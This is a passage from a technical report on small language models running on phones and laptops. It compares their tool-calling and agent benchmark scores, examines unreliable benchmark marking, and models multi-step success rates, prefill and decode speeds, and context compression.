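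Lee's word-matching index picked the right action for 162 of the 164 closely worded requests, but for only 85 of the 166 paraphrases. It should have declined the 150 requests that the device couldn't handle, but it chose a local action for 134 of them, because an index of this kind always returns the closest match, even if it is a poor one. Of the 70 actions, 51 change something on the device, so many of these mistakes would do more than show the wrong information.

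Lee then added a separate gate that decides whether any local action fits before the index picks one. This cut the 134 mistakes to 12. The gate uses a small neural network that compares meanings rather than letters. To see whether the network was needed, Lee also tried a gate built from the index's own scores. He measured each gate's AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random request that fits a local action above a random one that doesn't (0.5 is guessing). For paraphrased requests, the AUC was 0.81 for the neural gate and 0.70 for the gate built from index scores.

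A cautious gate also rejects requests it should accept. In the version Lee preferred, 376 of the 600 requests stayed on the device, although 450 could have. Nine of the 150 unsuitable requests still led to a local action. That version asks the user to confirm doubtful choices. Lee simulated a user who always answers correctly, but real users will sometimes tap "yes" without reading.

He also gave the requests to two small language models. With all 70 actions in its prompt, Qwen3-4B chose correctly for 98% of the closely worded requests and 80% of the paraphrases, compared with 77% and 53% for Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B. When the index first narrowed the list to five actions, LFM2.5 improved to 92% and 75%, while Qwen3-4B got slightly worse. A short list of tools can help a weaker model a lot. Over all 600 requests, including those where the right response was to chat, ask a question or pass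 the request on, Qwen3-4B with the full list was right only 67% of the time.

Lee's figures don't cover arguments, and he wrote all the requests himself. The overall results would depend heavily on how often real users paraphrase and how often they ask for something the device can't do.

### The Berkeley leaderboard

Developers most often quote the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), from the University of California, Berkeley. Its current version, V4, has more than 5,000 test items in 22 categories. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), which uses a sample of 309 single-turn items, describes some of them. The test's makers wrote some of the requests, and those in the "live" part come from real users. "Parallel" items need two or more independent calls, such as the weather in two cities. An item counts as correct only if the model makes every required call with the right arguments.

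BFCL also has tasks that take several turns and items where no function is relevant. The overall score combines all of these, so it isn't purely a single-call score.

The table gives overall scores for recent small models. The scores for Gemma 4 and the smaller Qwen3.5 models come from Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-VL-3B for Better and Faster Vision Capabilities for the Edge*. The Phi score comes from monday8am's *BFCL Model comparison*, a personal table from December 2025, and may not be exactly comparable. ASCII.jp reports the remaining two scores, which are also Liquid AI's own figures. Parameter counts include lookup tables, so Gemma's are higher than its "effective" sizes.

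| Model | Total parameters | Overall BFCL score |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 21.7 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5.1 billion | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2.3 billion | 33.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 billion | 40.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.7 billion | 53.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 62.8 |
| LFM3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 71.4 |

Liquid AI competes with the companies whose models it tested, but another test supports at least one of its figures. In *Toolcall-2B*, an individual developer ran Qwen3.5-2B on BFCL V4 and got 33.85.

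Llama 3.2's results from the XGrammar-2 experiments are older and measure only whether the calls were correct. They range from 6% for the 1-billion-parameter version without constrained decoding to 78% for the 3-billion-parameter version with it. These results aren't directly comparable with the V4 scores.

The marking is also unreliable. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts review how four tool-calling tests had marked a model's answers. The experts disagreed with 92 of 496 official results, including 40 of 200 on BFCL V4. Some answers to multi-turn tasks failed because of punctuation or details unrelated to the request. On LiveMCPBench, where a language model marks the answers, the same setup scored from 57.9% to 76.8% over 23 runs.

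Errors like these don't necessarily change which model comes out ahead. Suppose the marking fails a fraction *a* of correct answers and passes a fraction *b* of wrong ones. A model that is truly right on a share *p* of the tasks then scores

*score* = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

If the error rates *a* and *b* are the same for two models, the difference between their scores is (1 − *a* − *b*) times the true difference. The errors shrink the gap, but the better model still scores higher as long as *a* + *b* is below 1.

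Marking errors distort comparisons between models when the error rates differ. Suppose two models are both right 65% of the time and the marking never passes a wrong answer. If it fails 20% of one model's correct answers and 10% of the other's, the models score 52% and 58.5%. A model that has learned the test's conventions, such as which optional arguments the reference answers include, could gain a lead of this size without being more useful.

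In their audit, Vaghasiya and colleagues checked BFCL with only one model, the much larger MiniMax-M2.7, and the BFCL failures they describe in detail are all multi-turn. The error rate for small models on single calls could therefore be higher or lower than 20%. Vaghasiya and colleagues also propose a replacement test, which gives them a reason to look hard for faults in the existing ones, but the faults they describe are real.

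### What specialised training buys

Liquid AI released LFM3-1.7B in October 2026. The company reports a BFCL V4 score of 71.39 for this model and 62.83 for Qwen3.5-9B, which has about five times as many parameters. *BFCL-V4* on LLM Stats, a site that collects published scores, lists Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model at 72.9. By these figures, LFM3-1.7B, which fits in about 1 GB at 4 bits, scores close to a model that needs roughly 200 GB.

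ASCII.jp also reports tests on which LFM3 scored lower than Qwen3.5-9B. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scored 63 against 80. On RULER, which tests whether a model can find information in a long text, it scored 66 against 87 at 128,000 tokens. The RULER result matters for tool use because a long session fills up with tool results that the model has to consult later.

A small model could plausibly match a large one at calling tools because the prompt already contains the functions and their descriptions. The model needs skill at matching and copying more than stored knowledge, and FunctionGemma acquired much of that skill from a few thousand examples. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-350M* reports a similar jump for a 350-million-parameter model, from 23 to 44 on the previous version of BFCL. But special training doesn't always help much. The Toolcall-2B developer fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B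 for tool calling and raised its score by only 2.5 points, from 33.85 to 36.35.

Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) reports that the model has a new architecture and was trained on 22 trillion tokens. The comparison with Qwen therefore doesn't separate the effects of architecture, general training and training on tool calling.

It is unclear how far to trust LFM3's lead of 8.6 points over Qwen3.5-9B. A group of outside users tried to reproduce Liquid AI's published scores for the earlier LFM2.5-2.6B. In a post on Liquid AI's page for that model, they report a BFCL V4 score of 49.43, against a published score of 56.88. That gap of 7.5 points is nearly as large as LFM3's lead. The group thinks undisclosed settings may be responsible, and asked Liquid AI for them. On a different test, they got 86%, 61.5% and 16% from the same Qwen model by changing only how the software handled its reasoning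 and read its answer.

Public tests have another problem. BFCL's questions are online, so a model may have seen them, or many like them, in training. According to *LFM2-1.2B-Tool*, Liquid AI used a private test for this older tool-calling model to keep memorised patterns from raising its scores, but outsiders can't check the result. Artificial Analysis partly addresses this by running part of BFCL itself on models that fit in 8 GB of memory, according to its *Consumer Inference Systems*, so readers don't have to rely on the developer's own scores.

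LFM3 is probably very good at calling tools for its size. Showing that it is better than Qwen3.5-9B would require independent runs with published settings, preferably on new questions.

### From one call to an agent

A phone assistant that carries out one command at a time needs little more than the skills these tests measure. A user who asks for the flashlight can see whether it comes on and ask again if it doesn't. A score of 90% on realistic commands would therefore be a fairly direct measure of how useful such an assistant is, provided the user can notice and undo the failures.

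Small models fall much further behind large ones as agents, which have to read the result of each call, decide what to do next and stop when the task is finished. In monday8am's table, Phi-4-mini scores 73 on the single-turn items that BFCL's makers wrote, compared with 89 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large model from Anthropic. Their overall scores are 22 and 69. Phi-4-mini also gets 81 on the items where no function is relevant, so its average on everything else, including the longer tasks, must be below 22. Even a model that got each call right 90% of the time would have only a 35% chance of making ten correct calls in a row, if errors were independent and it never recovered from one.

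Anyone who has a model's weights can still improve on a low score by adding constrained decoding, shortening the list of tools or training the model further. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee raised FunctionGemma from 29% to 76.5% on the new phone actions with two passes through about 8,500 synthetic examples. This training can run on a single graphics card or a Mac.

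## Tests of whole tasks

Suppose an agent needs *n* steps to finish a task, every step has to succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p* whatever happened before. The chance of finishing is then

*P* = *p*ⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 85% of the time finishes a ten-step task about 20% of the time, compared with 82% for one that gets each step right 98% of the time. By the same formula, the agent has an even chance of finishing a task of about 4 steps at 85% and 34 steps at 98%. A difference that looks small in a test of single calls can therefore determine whether a model is useful as an agent.

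### When steps depend on each other

Success rates on real tasks can be higher or lower than this formula gives. An agent can notice a failed step and try again. If it repairs a share *r* of its failures, the success rate per step rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. An agent that gets 85% of steps right and repairs four out of five failures has an effective rate of 97%, and its chance of finishing ten steps rises from 20% to 74%. Oberoi reports that Meta claims Muse Glimmer can recover from failed steps in this way. Some mistakes can't be fixed by retrying, such as an email sent to the wrong person.

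Failures also cluster in hard tasks. Suppose a model gets every step right in half of its tasks and 70% of steps right in the other half. It still averages 85% per step, but it finishes 51% of ten-step tasks because it always completes the easy half.

Errors can also compound. A wrong result stays in the conversation, and the model may treat it as fact ten steps later. The conversation also gets longer, which makes it harder to find what matters. If a model's success rate starts at 98% and falls by one percentage point with each step, it completes ten steps 51% of the time, compared with 82% if the rate stayed at 98%. Small models are especially prone to this decline. MRCR tests whether a model can pick out the right passage from eight similar ones in a very long text. Google DeepMind reports that at 128,000 tokens, the 31B version of Gemma 4 scores 66%, the 12B 43% and the phone-sized E2B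 19%.

A single-call score does not show which of these effects will be larger, so researchers run the model in a simulated shop, phone or computer and check what it has achieved at the end.

### Serving a simulated customer

tau2-bench tests a model as a customer service agent. A second language model plays the customer, with instructions about what the customer wants. The tested model gets a written company policy and tools that read and change a database of, for example, orders. At the end, a program checks mainly whether the database is in the right state, so a model that refunds the wrong item fails even if it was polite. If the policy forbids a refund that the customer keeps pushing for, the right result may be an unchanged database.

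Google DeepMind publishes an average over three parts of the test.

| Model | tau2-bench, average of three parts |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 69.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 68.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 76.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.2% |

All of these figures come from the developer. If every task took ten steps and the simple formula held, E2B would get 87% of steps right, E4B 92% and the 12B 96%. A gap of nine percentage points per step would then explain why E2B fails most tasks and the 12B completes most of them.

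Gemma 4 E2B, which runs on a phone, beats the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model from 2025. But Google tested Gemma 3 without step-by-step reasoning, while all the Gemma 4 models can reason before they answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better training.

The result also depends on how an app handles that reasoning. Google DeepMind tells developers to keep the model's reasoning in the conversation between tool calls and remove it before the user's next turn. If an app deleted it after every call, the model would have to continue the task without its earlier reasoning.

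Google also quotes scores for the retail part alone, and for Gemma 4 these are higher than the averages. The other parts involve an airline, whose rules have many conditions, and a telephone company, where some of the settings are on the customer's own phone and the model has to talk the customer through changing them. Retail tasks mostly involve finding an order and changing it correctly, which is probably why Gemma does better on them. The average is the better guide to how well a model works as an agent in general.

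### Independent runs

Artificial Analysis ran its own tests on four of the Gemma 4 models in April 2026, before the 12B existed. On its Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several tests, E2B scored 15, E4B 19, the 26B A4B 31 and the 31B 39. Gemma 3 27B scored 10. The models rank in the same order as in Google's table, with E2B again ahead of the much larger Gemma 3. These results independently support Google's ranking, but not its exact percentages on tau2-bench.

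Artificial Analysis also found Gemma 4 weaker as an agent than Qwen models of similar size. On its separate Agentic Index, Gemma 4 26B A4B scored 32 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 44. Artificial Analysis describes Gemma 4 E2B more modestly than Google does, as suitable for background tasks, "basic function calling" and understanding images and sound on phones.

Design for Online's *Qwen3.5 4B (Non-reasoning)*, which copies data from Artificial Analysis, lists a tau2-bench score of 87.7% for a Qwen model small enough for a phone, with reasoning switched off. The Decoder's *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5* describes a February 2026 comparison by Alibaba in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 87.1 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus 91.6. These results are puzzling because, taken at face value, they mean that a 4-billion-parameter model had caught up with one of the strongest models in the world.

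It almost certainly hadn't, because Artificial Analysis seems to use only the telecom part of the test. Doubleword, a company that sells access to models, lists a 35B-A3B model's results beside the Artificial Analysis index and labels its score of 95 "τ²-Bench Telecom". A score on one part isn't comparable to Google's average of three, and the figures in Alibaba's comparison may cover a different set of parts.

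The 4-billion-parameter model did far worse on TerminalBench Hard, where a model has to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. It scored 11.4%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger model that runs on laptops, scored 25.8% on that test but 85.1% on tau2-bench, slightly less than the small model (Design for Online's *Qwen3.6 35B A3B (Non-reasoning)* lists both scores). Since the larger model does no better on tau2-bench, that test probably no longer measures much of the difference that matters between the two.

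Training may explain the high scores. According to The Decoder, the Qwen team greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. The team says it widened the range and difficulty of its practice tasks and did not tune the model to individual tests, and that agent skills improved most. But a shop or phone company with a fixed policy and a dozen tools is easy to simulate, and a model that has practised in many such simulations may do well on tau2-bench because it resembles them. A company that wants a customer-service agent could use that skill, but it doesn't carry over to a command line.

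Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index combines nine tests, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, but no longer includes tau2-bench.

### Operating a phone through its screen

Most phone apps don't offer tools to a language model, but an agent can still use these apps the way a person does, by looking at the screen and tapping. In *OpenPhone*, Jiang and Huang (2025) tried to do this with a model small enough to run on the phone. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 3-billion-parameter Alibaba model that can read images.

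At each step, the model receives the user's request and a new screenshot. It reasons about the screenshot, writes a short note, and makes one function call, such as a tap on a numbered button. The note records what is on the screen, how far the task has progressed, what should happen next and what might go wrong. The system keeps only the notes from earlier steps, because old screenshots would soon fill the model's memory. Ten or twenty notes take up as much space as a few images.

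Jiang and Huang trained the model in two stages. In the first, it learned to imitate worked examples. Recordings of people using phones contain the right taps but not the reasons for them, so larger models wrote the reasoning. In the second stage, the model made several attempts at the same step and received a reward *r* for each, mainly for choosing the right action. The training then strengthened or weakened each attempt according to

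*A* = (*r* − average reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

For example, if one of four attempts gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the successful attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all four fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that step. Jiang and Huang therefore started with imitation, which makes at least one success more likely.

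The resulting agent was tested on AndroidLab, a set of 138 tasks in Android apps. The agent had to finish each task and declare it finished. A language model then judged success from the record of steps and the final screen.

| System | Parameters | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, cloud only) | not public | 56.5% |
| OpenPhone with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 billion plus cloud | 47.1% |
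| AutoGLM-Mobile | 9 billion | 46.4% |
| V-Droid | 8 billion | 38.4% |
| UI-Tars-7B | 7 billion | 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 32 billion | 31.2% |
| OpenPhone alone | 3 billion | 15.2% |
| OpenPhone without training | 3 billion | 2.2% |

After training, the small model completed 21 tasks, up from 3. It would have completed 10 with imitation alone and 12 with reinforcement alone, so it needed both to reach 21. The notes mattered even more, because an agent that can't remember what it has already tried will repeat it. Without them, the model completed 6 tasks.

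Still, at 15.2%, the phone-sized model fails about six tasks out of seven. Jiang and Huang describe it as matching models one size larger, which is true of some. GLM-4-9B, a fine-tuned model with 9 billion parameters, completed 21.0%, and with only 138 tasks, a six-point gap could be chance. But UI-Tars-7B completed more than twice as many tasks as the phone-sized model. The two best models below 10 billion parameters also had the advantage of a text description of the screen's buttons and fields, which AutoGLM-Mobile used along with the image and V-Droid used alone.

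Connecting OpenPhone to Gemini 2.5 Pro tripled its success rate. Before a task starts, the system estimates its difficulty and decides at which step to start checking the small model and how often. It looks for repeated actions, departures from a sensible route and poor choices. If it finds any of these, the cloud model takes over for the rest of the task.

The 47.1% is mostly due to Gemini. In further tests with several cloud models, the cloud model carried out about 65% of the steps and the small model did the rest. Cloud calls fell by only about 10% compared with using the cloud model for everything, because the checks require calls to a model and a task that begins with mistakes takes more steps. Jiang and Huang found that many of the small model's failures came only at the last step, so a slightly better small model could reduce cloud calls a good deal further.

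While the cloud model controls the agent, Google receives the screenshots and can refuse to continue. The version that runs entirely on the phone, which completed 15% of the tasks, has no such check.

These results are from 2025 and will understate what phones can do now. The Qwen model that OpenPhone is built on is at least two generations old, and Gemma 4's phone versions can also read screens. Jiang and Huang ran their model on a desktop graphics card, and they consider 7 billion parameters too heavy for a phone. In their view, the 7- to 9-billion-parameter systems, which scored 33% to 46%, are too large for most users' phones. This report uses a looser limit of about 10 billion parameters, under which those systems are the best phone agents in the table.

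The evidence on phone-sized models is uneven. By Google's own figures, they complete a quarter to two fifths of customer-service tasks, though Qwen3.5-4B scored much higher on one type of these tasks in an independent test. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters did worse when they had to find their own way through apps or a command line, with success rates of 15% (the developers' own figure) and 11% (an independent one). A phone can run an agent that finishes some short jobs with a fixed set of tools, but few people would let it use their apps unsupervised.

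### Working at a command line

Laptops have room for models several times larger than phones do, and they offer a command line. Terminal-Bench gives a model a task to do on the command line and checks whether its commands worked. The benchmark has several versions, and their scores aren't comparable.

| Model | Version | Score | Who ran or published the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2.0 | 51.5% | Alibaba, its developer |
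| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2.0 | 24.6% | Public leaderboard |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0 | 42.9% | Alibaba, a competitor |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.1 | 60.7% | Meta, a competitor |
| Gemma 4 31B | Hard | 36% | Artificial Analysis |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Hard | 33% | Artificial Analysis |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reasoning off | Hard | 25.8% | Artificial Analysis |

The two figures at the top are for the same model on the same version of the test, but one is twice the other. Alibaba's 51.5 comes from The Decoder's *Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6 leads Google's Gemma 4 across agentic coding benchmarks*, and the leaderboard score comes from AI Productivity's *Qwen3.6-35B Beats Gemini 2.5 Pro*. On the same leaderboard, Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion parameters, scored 23.9%. The two figures could both be correct, because a model reaches the command line through an agent program, which controls how the job is described,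 how much of each result the model sees, and how long it can run. A developer will usually choose a program and time limit that suit its model, but other testers may not choose the same ones.

A laptop buyer can expect something between the two, depending on the software. The leaderboard's comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 19.6%, also depends on the software. A laptop can now probably do about as well at a command line as a leading cloud model from 2025 did in an ordinary agent program, but this doesn't show that the laptop matches what Google could have got out of Gemini.

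Reasoning also affects scores. Alibaba ranks Qwen3.6-35B-A3B above Gemma 4 31B and Artificial Analysis ranks it below, but Artificial Analysis tested Gemma with reasoning on, and the Qwen score in the table is for reasoning off. Reasoning takes time because the model has to write it out. In the April tests, Qwen3.5-27B wrote 98 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, while Gemma 4 31B wrote 39 million and scored only three points lower. On a laptop, where the user waits for every token, many people would accept the slightly lower score in exchange for fewer tokens.

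### Repairing software and using a desktop

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software by running each project's tests on the changed code. Alibaba Cloud reported that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fixed 73.4% of the bugs, compared with 70.0% for its predecessor and 52.0% for Gemma 4 31B. The bugs and their fixes are public, so any of these models may have seen some of them in training.

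Gemma 4 26B A4B scored only 17.4% in the same table. Google reports that this model is only nine points behind the 31B on tau2-bench, so it seems unlikely to be three times worse at repairing software. Its tool calls may not have worked well with the agent program Alibaba used. A company has little reason to investigate a rival model's low score, so the 17.4% is weak evidence of the model's ability.

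Meta's results for Muse Glimmer are more persuasive because some of them are unflattering. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Glimmer* reports that it scored 65.9% on OSWorld-Verified, which tests how well a model operates a desktop computer through its screen. Qwen3.6-27B, which is slightly smaller, scored 75.6%. Qwen also did better on command-line tasks and on SWE-bench Verified, where it scored 77.2%. By Meta's own account, then, its new agent model is better at reasoning and coordinating tools than at operating a computer directly. But people who follow Meta's instructions for connecting it to OpenClaw will be asking it to operate a computer.

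Others can check the scores because Meta published its methods with them, but nobody outside the company had done so when DataNorth wrote. The copy of the model card in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* mentions "strong success rates" on tests including SWE-bench and a successor to tau2-bench.

Still, completing about two thirds of desktop tasks is a high score for a model that fits on a home computer. OpenPhone's base model could hardly operate a screen before training, and completed 2% of its phone tasks. The difference between the two scores doesn't measure progress, because the tests are different and the desktop model has ten times as many parameters.

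Microsoft's Fara-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from late 2025, operates a web browser from screenshots. Like OpenPhone, it stays small by specialising in one kind of work, giving up much of a general model's range. Microsoft trained it to stop and ask the user before steps that need personal data or consent, such as paying for something. Because this check is trained behaviour, someone with the weights could train it away.

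### The newest laptop model

Alibaba's Qwen4 reached laptops in December 2026. *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026) announces it on Hugging Face under the heading "Cutting-edge intelligence on-device". Qwen's page on Hugging Face lists 57 billion parameters for Qwen4-35B-A3B, although the name suggests that it needs the same memory as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. At 4 bits, 57 billion parameters take up 28.5 GB, which would rule out most laptops, while 35 billion take up 17.5 GB.

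The extra 22 billion may be in lookup tables that can stay in storage, as in Google's phone models. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* lists the embeddings, which are tables of this kind, among the parts Alibaba changed in Qwen4. If so, the model still fits on a laptop with 24 or 32 GB of memory.

Anyone who downloads the laptop model should not expect the scores that Alibaba advertised for Qwen4-Max a few weeks earlier. In Alibaba's own runs of DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, Qwen4-Max got 75.7%, GPT-6.1 Sol 75.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 74.2%. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, 71 billion of them active for each token, and Alibaba offers it only through its servers. The laptop model has about 3 billion active parameters. The two share a design and a name, so a headline about "Qwen4" could refer to either.

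### How often a laptop agent has to succeed

Laptop-sized models, unlike phone-sized ones, now finish a useful share of long tasks. Their developers report 69% to 77% on tau2-bench for Gemma 4 12B and 31B, 73% on SWE-bench Verified for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and 66% on desktop tasks for Muse Glimmer. Scores in independent tests on harder command-line tasks are lower, between about 25% and 36%. Ordinary users with ordinary software will probably get results closer to the independent figures.

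A success rate of 25% is more useful than it sounds if a program can check the result, as it can when the task is to make a failing piece of software pass its tests. The user can then run the agent again until it succeeds. With a success rate *s* and *k* independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

For *s* = 25% and four attempts, this is 68%. In practice it would be lower, since a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again for the same reason. But another attempt on a laptop takes only time and electricity, and outsiders don't see how many attempts the model made.

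Repeated attempts don't help when a single mistake can do real damage, such as deleting the wrong folder or paying the wrong bill. For these tasks, even the developers' own best figure, 77%, would be too low for most people to leave the agent unattended.

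## Measurements on real devices

A model processes the prompt (prefill) before it generates a tool call (decode), and engineers measure the speed of both stages in tokens per second. The stages depend on different parts of the hardware, so a phone can be fast at one and slow at the other.

### Reading and writing speeds

To write one token, the processor needs nearly all of the model's weights. They don't fit inside the processor, which therefore fetches them from memory again for every token. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes that memory can deliver per second, sets the limit:

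decode speed ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Zheng and colleagues report that the 288 MB FunctionGemma generates 142 tokens per second on a Pixel 7 Pro, which means reading about 41 GB per second. PrismML's 3.9 GB version of Bonsai 27B generates 11 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, or about 43 GB per second. Bonsai's file is 13.5 times as large, and it runs at about one-thirteenth the speed. The phones are three years apart, so the close match is partly luck, but file size explains most of the difference in speed.

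In prefill, the whole prompt is available at the start. The processor can fetch a weight once and use it for many tokens, and it spends most of its time on arithmetic, roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token:

prefill speed ≈ usable operations per second ÷ (2 × number of parameters)

The two versions of Bonsai 27B, a 7.2 GB file and a 3.9 GB file, have the same number of parameters. On a laptop with Apple's M5 Pro chip, switching to the smaller file raises decode speed from 26 to 44 tokens per second, but prefill speed only from 393 to 421.

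The decode formula also explains why Alibaba's laptop models use only a small share of their parameters for each token. At 4 bits, a laptop reads about 1.5 GB of weights per token to run Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, compared with 13.5 GB for a 27-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could therefore generate text up to nine times as fast on the same laptop, although it needs more memory.

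The speeds below come from the models' developers. Google's documentation for Gemma 4 lists most of that model's speeds, and its announcement of Agent Skills gives the speeds on the Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B* doesn't name the phone used in its tests.

| Device | Model | Prefill (tokens/s) | Decode (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 7 Pro, main processor | FunctionGemma | 1,916 | 142 |
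| Galaxy S26 Ultra, main processor | Gemma 4 E2B | 557 | 47 |
| Galaxy S26 Ultra, graphics processor | Gemma 4 E2B | 3,808 | 52 |
| iPhone 17 Pro, graphics processor | Gemma 4 E2B | 2,878 | 56 |
| MacBook Pro M4, graphics processor | Gemma 4 E2B | 7,835 | 160 |
| Raspberry Pi 5, main processor | Gemma 4 E2B | 133 | 7.6 |
| Galaxy S26 Ultra, graphics processor | Gemma 4 E4B | 1,293 | 22 |
| Unnamed phone | LFM2.5-2.6B | not given | 30 |
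| iPhone 17 Pro Max | Bonsai 27B, 3.9 GB | 111 | 11 |

On the Galaxy, the graphics processor reads seven times as fast as the main processor but writes only slightly faster, presumably because both use the same memory.

Software can partly get around the bandwidth limit. In speculative decoding, a small helper drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass, so reading the weights once can produce more than one token. Google claims that this kind of method makes Gemma 4 write up to 2.2 times as fast on phone graphics processors. PrismML's version makes generation 1.37 times as fast on a data-centre chip but doesn't yet speed it up on Apple's chips, where the checking takes more time than it saves.

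Poor software can also waste most of the hardware's speed. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen2.5-1.5B on a Galaxy S24 Ultra, and it took 91 seconds to read a prompt of about 270 tokens. That is about 3 tokens per second, on a phone two generations older than the one on which Google reports 3,808. They attribute the slowness to the runtime and a setting they chose to limit heat. *lm-Meter* (2025) also found prefill to be the main bottleneck on Pixel phones, whereas on servers that handle a few requests at a time it is usually decode. The speeds that developers report therefore show what a well-tuned app can reach, and many apps will be slower.

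### A ten-step task, timed

Suppose an agent starts with a 3,000-token prompt containing its instructions and tool descriptions. At each of ten steps it writes 100 tokens and gets back a 400-token result. The time spent on the model is

time = tokens read ÷ prefill speed + tokens written ÷ decode speed

The agent writes 1,000 tokens in total. How much it reads depends on whether the runtime keeps its stored results (the KV cache) between steps. If *L* is the length of the first prompt, *o* the output per step, *r* the length of each result and *n* the number of steps, the model reads

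- without reuse: *nL* + (*o* + *r*) × *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 = 52,500 tokens
- with reuse: *L* + *r*(*n* − 1) = 6,600 tokens

Without reuse, the reading grows with the square of the number of steps. At the published speeds, the task takes this many seconds:

| Device and model | Reading, no reuse | Reading, reuse | Writing | Total, no reuse | Total, reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Pro M4, Gemma 4 E2B | 7 | 1 | 6 | 13 | 7 |
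| Galaxy S26 Ultra (graphics), Gemma 4 E2B | 14 | 2 | 19 | 33 | 21 |
| Galaxy S26 Ultra (main), Gemma 4 E2B | 94 | 12 | 21 | 116 | 33 |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, Bonsai 27B | 473 | 59 | 91 | 564 | 150 |

So a current phone can finish a ten-step task with a small model in about 20 seconds, plus whatever time the tools take. With the much stronger Bonsai model, the same task takes two and a half minutes, or more than nine minutes if the app discards the cache.

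These times are optimistic. Google's figures seem to come from prompts of about 1,000 tokens, and both phases slow down as the conversation grows. The example also leaves out reasoning, which most of the agents that scored well in the tests of whole tasks used. If the model writes 900 tokens of reasoning before each call, the writing alone takes more than three minutes on the Galaxy and 15 on the iPhone.

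An app can accidentally lose the benefit of reuse, because the runtime can normally reuse its stored results only up to the first changed token. If the app updates the time at the top of the prompt, or shortens an early message to save space, the model has to process everything after that point again.

### Keeping the conversation short

In *Efficient On-Device Agents via Adaptive Context Management*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2025) of Samsung's US research lab measured what fills the context of a 3-billion-parameter agent on a Galaxy S25. Tool descriptions took up 3,246 tokens on average before the user had typed anything. The record of messages, calls and results then grew to about 5,000 tokens in tasks with several tools, and to more than 10,000 when the agent consulted a larger cloud model, because that model's answers were long. Storing 10,000 to 20,000 tokens of context took 500 MB to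 1 GB of memory on top of the model's weights.

The tool descriptions were shortened in two stages. Removing formatting and other material the model didn't need brought the average down to 2,120 tokens. In the second stage, the model received only each tool's name and a short summary, then the full description after it picked a tool. This left 347 tokens at the start, cut the memory for them from 177 MB to 55 MB, and made the first output token appear about five times sooner.

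An add-on of 119 million parameters, trained to summarize the conversation, writes a short note after each exchange. The note records goals, exact values such as a booking number, finished steps and errors that still matter. The app adds the note to the earlier ones and discards the original text. Because the old notes don't change, the runtime can reuse its stored results for them. Over 25 turns, the notes totaled 100 or 200 tokens in tasks with several tools and about 500 in those with cloud answers. OpenPhone, the screen-operating agent, uses notes in much the same way.

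Removing text from the agent's context sometimes improved its choice of tools. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh ran 406 tasks with simulated users and scored which tools the agent called, where 1 means it called every required tool and no others. With the stricter of two simulated users, the agent scored 0.51 on tasks with several tools when it kept the full history, 0.69 with notes instead, and 0.73 with notes and short tool descriptions. Agents with the full history sometimes repeated a failed call even though the history still contained the error message.

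But notes can leave out details the agent needs later. On ToolAlpaca, a separate set of tasks with more details to remember, the agent called 90% of the required tools with the full history, 72% with notes, and 58% with both methods. It made fewer unnecessary calls with notes and with both methods, which kept the combined scores close (0.69, 0.67 and 0.65), but a task with a missing call is usually unfinished. The scores also don't measure whether the arguments were right.

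Each note takes 1.31 seconds to write, or about 13 seconds over ten steps. In the timing example, reading the tool results took the Galaxy S26 Ultra only about a second with reuse, so the notes would slow it down. The notes make more sense for an assistant that stays open all day, or on a phone with little memory to spare.

### Compressing a 27-billion-parameter model

In July 2026, PrismML released Bonsai 27B, a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. The 3.9 GB version has parameters that are all −1 or +1. A larger version also allows 0 and should in theory take up 5.9 GB. PrismML tested both against the 54 GB original on 15 benchmarks.

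| Test | Original, 54 GB | 5.9 GB version | 3.9 GB version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 benchmarks | 85.0 | 80.5 | 76.1 |
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 |
| Tool use, average of the two below | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 |
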